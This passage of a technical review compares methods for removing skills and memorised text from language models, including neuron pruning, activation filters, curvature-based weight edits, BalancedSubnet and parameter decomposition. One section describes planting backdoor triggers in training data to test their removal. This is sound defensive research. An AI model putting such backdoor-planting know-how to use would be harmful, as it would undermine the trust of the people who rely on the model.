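Both starting points are the unedited GPT-2 Large, yet they differ in toxicity and in perplexity (16.4 against 18.0), so the two set-ups must have differed in some way. Each share is also based on 1,000 generated comments, so 0.3% and 0.8% are three and eight comments. At most, the comparison suggests that the methods perform about equally well on this task.

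A second toxicity test exposed a weakness of neuron pruning. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama 2 7B, the share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity barely changed, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But after a second step of the same size, MMLU accuracy could drop to zero and perplexity could rise above 100,000. Pruning attention neurons alone never caused this. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they had deleted a few "critical" feed-forward neurons, which have very large activations and which the model's normalisation of its activations depends on. Nothing in the score specifically prevents the removal of such neurons, since it depends only on the ratio between the two datasets.

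The remaining comparison tested how well each method made a classifier forget one class from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When the class was "rocket", selective pruning reduced accuracy on it to zero and left accuracy on the other classes at 89.4%, compared with 89.8% for the original model and 90.1% for a model retrained without rockets. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the data being forgotten, also reduced rocket accuracy to zero and left 88.9% on the other classes. For "mushroom", accuracy on the forgotten class was 3.0% after pruning and zero after dampening. Pruning again kept higher accuracy on the other classes, by about one percentage point.

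Plain fine-tuning did much worse, keeping 85.5% accuracy on the other classes but still recognising 60.1% of the rockets. It was a weak baseline, though, because it was just five more rounds of training on the retain set, with nothing in the loss to make the model forget. Three training methods designed for unlearning are a fairer comparison. They all reduced accuracy on rockets to zero but kept only 84.0% to 87.6% on the other classes, so pruning was more precise. This advantage may not carry over fully to language models, since one image class out of a hundred is a much narrower target than coding.

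Pochinkov and Schoots didn't compare pruning with gradient ascent or RMU on a language model. They also didn't run a relearning test, so these results don't settle their hypothesis about eradication.

### Changing activations while the model runs

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, argue that deleting neurons is too crude because most neurons have several uses. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they found that two neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords and operators also respond to numbers. They propose two alternatives that leave the weights unchanged.

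Neuron Adjust works on the number a neuron receives before it applies its activation function. The developer runs the model on forget and retain text and records, for each neuron, the mean and standard deviation of that number on each (μ_f and σ_f for the forget text, μ_r and σ_r for the retain text). Both sets of values are assumed to follow a normal distribution. When the model is in use and the neuron receives a value v, the method works out p_f and p_r, the likelihood of v under each distribution. If v is more likely under the retain distribution, it stays. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), the method replaces it with

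μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f) / σ_f.

Suppose a neuron averages 3 on code and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A value of 1 is closer to the mathematics average, so it is left unchanged. A value of 2 is more typical of code, and with a probability of about 82% it becomes 1. Because of the minus sign in the formula, a value 1 below the code average becomes a value 1 above the mathematics average, so the method scrambles the signal as well as shifting it. Li, Sun and Weng apply this only to the neurons whose averages differ most between the two skills, up to 3% of neurons in the tests on mathematics and code.

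Their other method, Key Space Detection, treats the activations of all the neurons in a layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one per neuron. Li and colleagues found that questions requiring the same skill fall in one region of this space. They enclose the forget questions in a box that extends a chosen number of standard deviations from the average in every dimension. If a new query lands inside the box, the system stops the model and returns a fixed message that the query is invalid. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations held nearly all the mathematics questions, and coding questions began to fall inside only when the box extended beyond 20.

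They tested the methods on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MBPP, which contains short Python exercises. Unlike next-token accuracy, these benchmarks measure whether the model can solve a problem or write a working program. Key Space Detection lowered performance on the forgotten skill by more than 80% in most tests, and lowered performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. When they made Llama 3 70B forget both skills at once, its score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K and from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP, while its MMLU score went from 64.9% to 64.8%.

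Neuron Adjust was less precise, most noticeably when the skill was a language. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also harmed at least one language that was meant to stay.

Li and colleagues used selective pruning as their baseline. It removed mathematics while preserving coding, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of the neurons deleted. In Llama 3 8B that would be about 46 neurons out of roughly 459,000. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that coding and mathematics share neurons. That would explain why pruning one skill harms the other, but it doesn't readily explain why deleting a few dozen neurons should ruin the model's output altogether. The critical neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots suspected in Llama 2 seem a more natural explanation, although neither group tested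 it.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) cites earlier work that judged about 85% of the neurons in the language models BERT and XLNet redundant. If that is right, a model depends on some neurons far more than others. Pruning by a score that ignores the total effect of deleting a neuron would then be safe in most of the network but do severe harm in a small part of it.

These comparisons favour the new methods somewhat, because Li and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each experiment and sized the box so that Key Space Detection would forget at least as much as Neuron Adjust. In their table of existing methods, they mark fine-tuning-based unlearning as failing to preserve a model's overall capability, but they did not run a fine-tuning method on these tasks.

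Neither method removes a capability in the sense used here. The model's weights still hold everything needed to write Python, and anyone with a copy of them can restore the skill without retraining by leaving out the extra code. Both methods are filters by the standard of persistence that Suslik and colleagues set. Key Space Detection is a classifier joined to a refusal, and a company that relied on it would depend on the box catching requests unlike the benchmark questions that defined it. The only extra check on coding was MBPP+, which has 35 times as many test cases for the programs but doesn't vary the way users ask for them. Li, Sun and Weng warn that a box may fit the shape of a skill's true region badly, in which case the system would also block unrelated queries.

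### Neuron pruning and gradient-based unlearning since 2025

Direct comparisons with gradient-based unlearning came later. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapt selective pruning to models that take both images and text. Their method, MANU, keeps the ratio of forget importance to retain importance but changes the importance measures so that three of the four capture how differently a neuron responds to text alone and to text with an image. A neuron that is equally active in both cases scores zero on those three, however strongly it responds to the person the model should forget.

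MANU, a method that removes knowledge by pruning neurons, was tested on a LLaVA 1.5 7B model fine-tuned on profiles of invented people. With a tenth of the profiles to forget, pruning 2% of the neurons lowered multiple-choice accuracy on them from 49.2% to 38.4%. Gradient ascent lowered it to 43.9%, gradient ascent with a retain term to 41.6% and negative preference optimisation to 47.4%. On the profiles meant to stay, MANU lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 44.9%, a slightly smaller drop than any of the other methods caused. It also removed knowledge more evenly across text and images, whereas the gradient methods often left the model able to answer text-only questions about people it no longer knew from their pictures.

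When the model had to forget 15% of the profiles, gradient ascent scored lower than MANU on the forget set (40.9% against 42.1%), as intended, but also on the retain set (40.4% against 46.9%). Raising the share of neurons that MANU deleted from 2% to 10% cut accuracy by another 3.6 points on the forget set and by 10.7 points on the retain set. This suggests that no neurons specific to the unwanted profiles were left to delete, although much of the knowledge remained. Liu, Dou and colleagues call MANU a preliminary study and did not test whether the deleted material could be recovered.

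Pruning looks less effective in a broader test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared selective pruning with four gradient-based methods on the same language models, using the TOFU biographies of invented authors. It measured forgetting by extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer word for word from only its beginning, and close to zero if it must first be given nearly the whole answer. The utility score combines nine measures of what the model should keep.

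| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: extraction | Llama 3.2 1B: utility | Llama 3.2 3B: extraction | Llama 3.2 3B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.199 | 0.120 | 0.384 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.123 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 0.584 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.126 | 0.487 | 0.082 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.561 | 0.054 | 0.664 |
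| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.486 | 0.187 | 0.589 |

On both models, selective pruning matched gradient ascent with a retain term almost exactly. RMU beat pruning on both forgetting and utility, and on the larger model negative preference optimisation also did so by a wide margin. RMU also did better on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. It lowered accuracy on the test from 58.3% to 47.9% and MMLU accuracy by 0.6 points, while pruning lowered test accuracy only to 51.5% and MMLU accuracy by 2.4 points.

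These figures describe the models immediately after the edit. When Chen and colleagues trained them further, pruning held up better than the other four methods on the smaller model but not on the larger one. They report selective pruning at only one setting, and deleting a different share of neurons might have struck a better balance. TOFU also tests the removal of particular facts, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots designed the method for broad skills. But the hacking test is close to their intended use, and pruning was the less precise method there too.

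Some newer methods combine the two approaches, which makes it harder to tell what the deletion contributes. Yagnik and colleagues implant facts in a model with LoRA, then apply gradient ascent, set the adapter dimensions most involved in the forget facts to zero, and train again to repair the damage. On Llama 3.2 3B, the model forgot 77.4% of the target facts and kept 71.6% of the others. With gradient ascent alone, it forgot 57.4% of the target facts and kept about 18 percentage points fewer of the others. But the repair stage could account for much of that gain. The test was also unusually favourable to deletion, because the facts had entered the model through a small adapter whose location was already known.

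Other methods use the search for important neurons only to choose which neurons to train. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes KLUE as applying gradient ascent with a retain term to 10% of the feed-forward neurons. *SIMU* (2025) reports a similar method on OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using forget and retain texts that closely resembled each other. It counts the 2,048 outputs of each feed-forward layer as neurons, for a total of 32,768. Only 1,768 were important to the forget set alone, while 14,968 were important to both sets. Training only the first group looked like a poor choice, so the main results came from training both groups. Training can adjust a shared neuron with the aim of preserving its other uses, whereas pruning can only delete it or leave it unchanged.

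## Deleting single weights and weight directions that hold memorised text

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does, and the pruning experiments suggest that many neurons serve several skills. But a neuron can have thousands of weights, and an unwanted skill may depend on only some of them. Zeroing those weights, or removing one direction from a weight matrix, might remove that skill and leave the neuron's other uses intact.

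Researchers have mostly tried such edits on memorised text, meaning training passages that a model can repeat word for word. They usually test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a passage, having it pick the most probable token at every step, and checking whether the continuation matches the original exactly.

Memorised text is easier to remove than a skill. The forget set can contain all of the text to be removed, whereas a set of Python functions is only a sample of what a model that can write Python could produce. Little else depends on any one passage, so losing it should do little harm. An edit also needs to cause only one wrong token to stop the model from reciting a passage exactly. If an edit lowered the chance of each correct token to 95%, and errors were independent, the model would complete a 48-token passage correctly only about 9% of the time. At 90% per token,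 the figure would be below 1%.

Very small disturbances can stop a recitation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the recitations that earlier researchers had recorded from the same Pythia models. They think the likely cause is tiny numerical differences between hardware and software set-ups.

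### Learning which weights to delete

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation. Three change the original training, three fine-tune the finished model, and eleven delete neurons or weights. The test models, TinyMem, have between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights and were trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text. The researchers planted corrupted sequences in the training data so that they would know what the models had memorised. Some sequences contained noise, meaning a few altered tokens, and others contained a backdoor, meaning a trigger after which one token repeats to the end of the sequence.

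The most successful deletion method, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights to delete. It gives every weight a score, starting from random values, and then repeats four steps:

1. Set the weights with the largest scores in each layer, ignoring sign, to zero. The developer decides how many.
2. Run the model on a mixture of memorised and ordinary sequences and calculate λ L(ordinary) − (1 − λ) L(memorised), where L is the average loss and λ sets the balance.
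3. Use gradients to adjust the scores so that the next choice of weights lowers this total.
4. Put the original weights back and choose again.

Gradient ascent with a retain term minimises the same loss, up to a constant factor. But BalancedSubnet uses the loss only to choose which weights to delete, so every weight in the final model is either zero or unchanged.

The table shows results for four-layer TinyMem models. "Subnet" is the same method without the term for ordinary sequences, and times are in seconds for a single edit.

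| Method | Numbers with noise: recited | Accuracy | Seconds | Wikipedia with backdoor: recited | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.7% | 97.0% | – | 100% | 63.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences only | 0% | 87.8% | 2.7 | 0% | 79.9 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences and all other data | 0% | 97.0% | 26.5 | 0% | 57.9 | 3,761 |
| Deleting neurons by activation | 0% | 87.4% | 0.3 | 100% | 63.2 | 0.2 |
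| Subnet | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0.2 | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% | 96.1% | 6.0 | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |

BalancedSubnet was the only deletion method that removed the backdoor from the Wikipedia model. The other ten left more than 93% of the backdoor sequences in place. Fine-tuning on all the data removed both kinds of memorised sequence and did less harm, but Sakarvadia and colleagues reject it because it was much slower. They also found that none of the three changes to the original training reliably prevented memorisation without harming the model. One, which penalises large singular values in the weight matrices, almost eliminated recitation of noise in the number model but had no effect on the backdoor.

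The speed advantage of deletion is smaller than it looks. Sakarvadia and colleagues report the best run for each deletion method, and for BalancedSubnet they tried up to 72 combinations of settings to find it. Repeating that search could take longer than the fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning methods also train only on clean text and don't raise the loss on the memorised sequences, so the results don't show how deletion compares with gradient-based unlearning.

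They then tested eight of the deletion methods, but no fine-tuning, on two Pythia models, using passages the models had memorised from their real training data. On Pythia 2.8B, BalancedSubnet cut the share of passages the model recited from 53.5% to 9.1% in 89 seconds, while perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0. On Pythia 6.9B, it cut the share from 89.3% to 6.5% in just under four minutes, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

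Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude from the Pythia results that deleting weights removes memorised text better than deleting neurons, but this difference doesn't seem to explain BalancedSubnet's precision. On Pythia 2.8B, the other weight methods raised perplexity to between 30 and 48, compared with 23 to 32 for the neuron methods. Subnet removed almost as much text as BalancedSubnet but raised perplexity to 30.1, so most of BalancedSubnet's gain came from including ordinary text in the search. None of the neuron methods tested included ordinary text, although selective pruning does, so the comparison between neurons and weights is less fair.

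### Removing flat directions

A developer can also remove memorised text without specifying which passages to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this by splitting each weight matrix into directions and deleting those that matter least on average. They measure this by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. Moving the weights a long way in a flat direction has little effect on the average loss.

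Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so they use an approximation called K-FAC. They run the model on about 20 million tokens and record two things for each feed-forward matrix W: the activations a that enter it, and the gradients g of the loss with respect to its output. Averaging gives two tables,

A = average of a aᵀ and G = average of g gᵀ.

The eigenvectors v_j of A are perpendicular directions in the incoming activations, and each eigenvalue μ_j measures how strong the activations are along its direction. The eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i of G do the same for the gradients. The matrix can then be written exactly as

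W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j,

and the estimated curvature along u_i v_jᵀ is λ_i μ_j. Each term is a rank-one matrix, as in parameter decomposition, but it comes from a direct calculation and not from a training run.

To edit the model, Merullo and colleagues sort the pairs of directions by curvature, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set C_ij to zero for the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, they kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers.

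Memorised text can lie in directions where the loss is flat on average, even though earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp. Both can be true because the curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage in 10,000 and zero for all the others, giving an average of 0.01. Another direction, with a curvature of 1 for every passage, has an average of 1. The first direction ranks much lower, even though it matters far more to its own passage.

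Merullo and colleagues compared this curvature edit with BalancedSubnet and with a simpler edit that drops the smallest components of a singular value decomposition (SVD). They took 1,000 memorised passages from the 7B model's training data, used half to train BalancedSubnet and choose settings for the curvature edit, and tested on the other half. They also tested on famous historical quotations, which neither method had used.

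| Edit | 7B: passages recited | 7B: quotations recited | 7B: perplexity | 1B: passages recited | 1B: quotations recited | 1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

All three edits suppressed the held-out passages, but only the curvature and SVD edits stopped most of the quotations. Those two would better suit a company that must stop its model from reciting anything. BalancedSubnet would be more precise for a company that has a list of infringing passages and might want its model to keep quoting famous speeches. It also kept the model's ten most probable next tokens closer to those of the original, scoring 0.97 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.91 for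 the other two.

On the 7B model, the SVD edit did almost as well as the curvature edit without using any text to find its directions. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the 1B model and on an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with a tenth of the labels deliberately wrong. The classifier reproduced 81.6% of the wrong labels before editing and 3.5% after either edit. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The curvature edit also raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

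The language models could still recite some memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the average run of tokens matching the original roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They do not claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and expect it would probably resurface with further training.

### Losses in arithmetic and factual recall

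The curvature edit did much more damage to some abilities than to others. These are scores for the 7B model:

| Test | No edit | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
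| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Computer science exam questions | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| Sports understanding | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

In one mathematics problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest city in a country barely changed.

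Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on directions that few other tasks use, which the edit treats like memorised text. For arithmetic, they can't tell whether the model has memorised the sums or has a precise mechanism for addition that uses such directions. Either way, low average curvature is a poor guide to what a developer can safely delete, because a skill that the model rarely uses may still be worth keeping.

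BalancedSubnet preserved arithmetic and facts better but caused losses elsewhere. Given the start of a memorised passage, the edited model often wrote "measure" over and over, and it sometimes did so after ordinary prompts too. Merullo and colleagues attribute the repetition to the gradient ascent in BalancedSubnet's loss.

### Tracing memorisation to individual weights

BalancedSubnet and the curvature edit both examine the finished model. Eichin and colleagues instead look for the weights that changed in a way that helped the model memorise a passage during training. A small training update changes the loss on a passage by roughly the sum, over all the weights, of

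(gradient of the loss with respect to the weight) × (change in the weight).

Each term is the influence of one weight. The influence is negative if training on a passage changes the weight so that the loss on that passage falls. The weights with the most negative influence contributed most to memorising the passage.

The Pythia models suit this method because EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout their training. Eichin and colleagues inserted the memorised passages into a sample batch of training text at each checkpoint and calculated the update that would follow, rather than finding when each passage had actually appeared in training. For each weight, they then added up the influences over 64 passages and all checkpoints up to a given point. They set the weights with the most negative totals to zero in the final model.

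In Pythia-1B, deleting the top 0.02% of eligible weights, at most about 200,000 of a billion, brought the number of passages the model could recite close to zero. Influences from the first 2,000 training steps, under 2% of the run, were enough to find these weights. With influences from later in training, a tenth as many deletions stopped the recitation completely. The same approach worked on the other models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

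To check for side effects, they measured the loss on 64 passages that the model had not memorised. The smaller deletions changed it by less than 0.1, or up to about 10% in perplexity, and only the largest deletions broke the model. As a rough comparison, BalancedSubnet raised the loss on different text by about 0.05 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.16 for Pythia 6.9B. A test on 64 short passages could easily miss damage to a particular skill, such as the loss of arithmetic after the curvature edit.

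Eichin and colleagues had to exclude the embeddings when choosing which weights to delete. When they included them, most of the highest-ranked weights were embeddings, and deleting more of them harmed the control passages at the same rate as it reduced recitation. A weight that changes a great deal while a model memorises a passage is therefore not necessarily a good one to delete to remove that passage.

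Eichin and colleagues also used the same 64 passages to find the weights and to test the deletion, so the results don't show whether the edit would stop the model from reciting anything else. They acknowledge that the edit's robustness and its effects on other predictions remain unclear.

### From recited text to skills

A model can stop reciting a passage without losing the information in it. When Eichin and colleagues zeroed one attention head in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the model could recite only six of the memorised passages, and its loss on control text rose by about 0.25. They suggest that the head is part of a mechanism that many recitations share. If so, deleting it may stop the model from recalling text that other weights still store. Using the same search, they found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

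Breaking one step in a process would be less effective against a skill, such as programming, than against memorised text, which has only one correct continuation. There are many ways to write a working program, so a model that can no longer use one may still use another.

The unintended losses from the curvature edit are some evidence that deleting weight directions can weaken a skill. But the model still solved about two-thirds as many school mathematics problems as before. Its score on computer science questions didn't fall, which suggests that removing flat directions would do little to a broad skill such as coding. The steep directions presumably matter more for coding, but they also matter for most other text.

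Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, give a formula for removing a whole concept that makes this problem explicit. Let F be the sum of x xᵀ over the activations x that enter a layer on the forget set, and R the same sum for the retain set. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − α W F (F + R)⁺,

where ⁺ is a generalised inverse and α sets the strength of the edit. In the simple case where F and R have the same eigenvectors, consider one of these directions, with strength p on the forget set and q on the retain set. With α = 1, the edit multiplies the layer's response along it by q / (p + q). It therefore removes directions that only the forget set uses, leaves those that only the retain set uses, and halves those that both use equally.

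This works well if other capabilities make little use of the target's directions. Kwon and colleagues could remove any one class from a ten-class image classifier while accuracy on the other nine stayed stable. If coding and English share most of their directions, the same formula would weaken both without removing either.

Sondej and colleagues tested deletion on a skill, coding in Python, in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters. They first deleted the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on Wikipedia text, a method close to selective pruning. They then deleted single weights, scoring each by the product of its input activation and the activation it feeds into. They describe this as "dramatically better" than deleting neurons and conclude that neurons are too coarse a unit. But using gradients to choose where to change the model worked better still.

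They give no figures for this comparison and list both kinds of deletion among their failed methods. In their standard test for this model, they allowed 300 passes of unlearning and then 300 passes of retraining on Python, and rejected any run that raised the loss on Wikipedia text by more than 0.05. A method scored well if the loss on Python was still high after retraining. Most of the methods they tried raised this loss at first, but retraining usually brought it back down quickly.

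Their final method, MUDMAN, trains the weights instead of deleting them. It combines Disruption Masking and the reactivated copy of the model with two further changes. The first rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant size, because it otherwise shrinks as the model forgets. In one test on Python, this raised the loss after retraining from 4.8 to 8.5, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 5,000. The second trains only the first matrix of each feed-forward layer, or the gating matrix in models that have one. These matrices control which neurons become active, and changing them did much less harm to general performance than changing the second feed-forward matrix. Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, but they left out the first stage of TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a relearning copy.

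They also tried restricting each update to the weights where a change would harm Python most and general text least. Changing about half of the weights they were training worked best. Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by deleting less than a thousandth of the weights. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because training changes each weight slightly while deletion removes it altogether, but the gap suggests that removing a skill requires changing a much larger share of the weights than removing a list of passages.

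## Ablating components found by parameter decomposition

The curvature edit splits a weight matrix into rank-one terms by a fixed calculation, and deleting the low-ranked terms weakened the model's arithmetic as well as its recall of memorised text. Parameter decomposition instead learns its terms through training, which aims to make each term matter on only some kinds of input. A developer could then look for terms that matter only on code and delete them.

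### How the method works

The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026. It splits each weight matrix into a remainder, Δ, and a set of rank-one subcomponents, each with a reading direction V_c and a writing direction U_c. Countless sets of subcomponents fit this description, because Δ can make up any difference between their sum and the original matrix, so training has to select a set that reflects how the network works.

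A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, takes in the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means that the model's prediction at that token depends on the whole subcomponent, while 0 means that removing some or all of the subcomponent should leave the prediction unchanged.

To check these values, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m_c between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0.3 can drop to 30% of its strength. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work without it. The loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and those of the masked model.

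Trying every combination of masks would take far too long, so VPD draws random masks from a uniform distribution and also finds adversarial masks, using gradient ascent to adjust them within their permitted ranges to increase the KL divergence as much as possible.

If every subcomponent had an importance of 1, the masks would change almost nothing and the loss would be low, but the decomposition would be useless. VPD therefore adds a penalty for importance, the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents and tokens, where p is a positive constant. A further penalty multiplies each g_c^p by log₂(1 + N), where N is the total of g_c^p for that subcomponent over the whole batch of text, so frequent use is penalized more heavily. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 64 tokens adds a penalty of 64 × log₂ 65, or about 385. Two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 on half of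 those tokens add 2 × 32 × log₂ 33, or about 323, so training favours splitting the subcomponent in two. This matters for deletion because a subcomponent used for both code and English causes the same problem as a shared neuron. The last term in the loss keeps Δ small.

VPD is the third version of the method. In the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, every component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the model's memory. APD also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and the researcher had to set in advance how many could be active at once. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these with rank-one subcomponents, learned importance values and random masks, and tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. VPD added the adversarial masks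 and the penalty on frequent use, and was the first version to decompose a whole language model.

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD doesn't decompose the embeddings, which leaves 28 million parameters. The model's 24 weight matrices yielded 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of about 205 of them, or 2%, per token.

### What adversarial masks add

Suppose 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to the score of some token, and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Their total effect is zero whether all of them are on or all are off, so they seem unnecessary. Random masks would rarely reveal that they matter, because the errors mostly cancel, typically leaving the total off by only about 0.3. But deleting only the 50 that subtract would raise the score by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150. An adversarial search should find this combination, and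 training would then have to raise the importance of those subcomponents or find different ones.

A developer should be able to use a subcomponent's importance values to estimate the side effects of deleting it in advance. If a subcomponent has an importance near zero on English text, training has tested the model on English with that subcomponent fully on, fully off and in between, together with the most harmful settings it could find for the other unimportant subcomponents. Deleting the subcomponent is the same as leaving it fully off permanently.

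In a test on the single prompt "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A simpler search found six subcomponents that produced "her" with a probability of 0.895 when everything else was switched off. But when Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary switch the others back on in harmful combinations, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that used adversarial masks from the start kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443. A developer who relied on the list of six could easily delete something the prediction needs.

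The adversarial training gives only limited protection. The masked model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. For a model with every weight matrix set to zero, it was about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against aiming for full robustness, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts the model isn't using. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people will realistically make. That could still be demanding for capability removal, which might mean deleting hundreds of subcomponents chosen because they are related. Their effects would be less likely to cancel than those of a random selection.

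The importance values also miss some of what the model uses. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the subcomponents with importance above zero, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

### Ablations and an edit in the 67-million-parameter model

Deleting a single subcomponent sometimes had a clear effect. On the princess prompt, removing one from the last attention layer made "his" the most likely word. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting one feed-forward subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, deleting another lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so the ablation had removed the choice of bracket but not the general tendency to close brackets.

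Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model without deleting anything. They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced one subcomponent's writing direction with one that strongly favours the letter "o" and left its reading direction unchanged. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

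For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix to do the same thing, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the 20 tokens on either side. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed predictions on nearby text less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions on other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed both less than the manual edit did. Fine-tuning was therefore more precise with enough data, but the manual edit needed no training beyond the decomposition.

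Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few subcomponents seemed to handle little else. They also used the first editing technique they tried and expect better ones exist. Goodfire, the company behind VPD, describes the edit as "brain surgery" in its *Paper Summary* but acknowledges that it performs less well than fine-tuning.

### Decomposing only what the target uses

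A full decomposition takes a lot of computation, and a developer who wants to remove one capability needs to find only the parts that implement it. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version finds those parts by training on two data streams, one of target text and one of general text.

On target text, an adversary can switch off any share of the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions by themselves. On general text, Δ stays fully on, so it can hold everything that the target text never uses, and training doesn't have to break that part down. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams, with twice the weight on general text, but never to Δ. A mechanism that only general text needs therefore ends up in Δ, and subcomponents for the target text incur a penalty if they respond to general text unnecessarily.

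In a toy model with 100 separate input features, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three features and recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms. Training converged in about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition.

They then used the 67-million-parameter model to check whether the results were consistent. They again targeted the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", with the completions "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random starting points found similar subcomponents, especially in their reading directions. The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them closely matched subcomponents from separate decompositions of each prompt. Of those 69, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only the pandas one, and 32 seemed to serve both.

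However, the number of subcomponents depends on the target text. The full decomposition of the same model uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on these two prompts. A targeted decomposition can merge parts that always act together on the target text, even if other text uses them separately. A developer therefore has to choose target text varied enough to separate the parts to remove from the rest.

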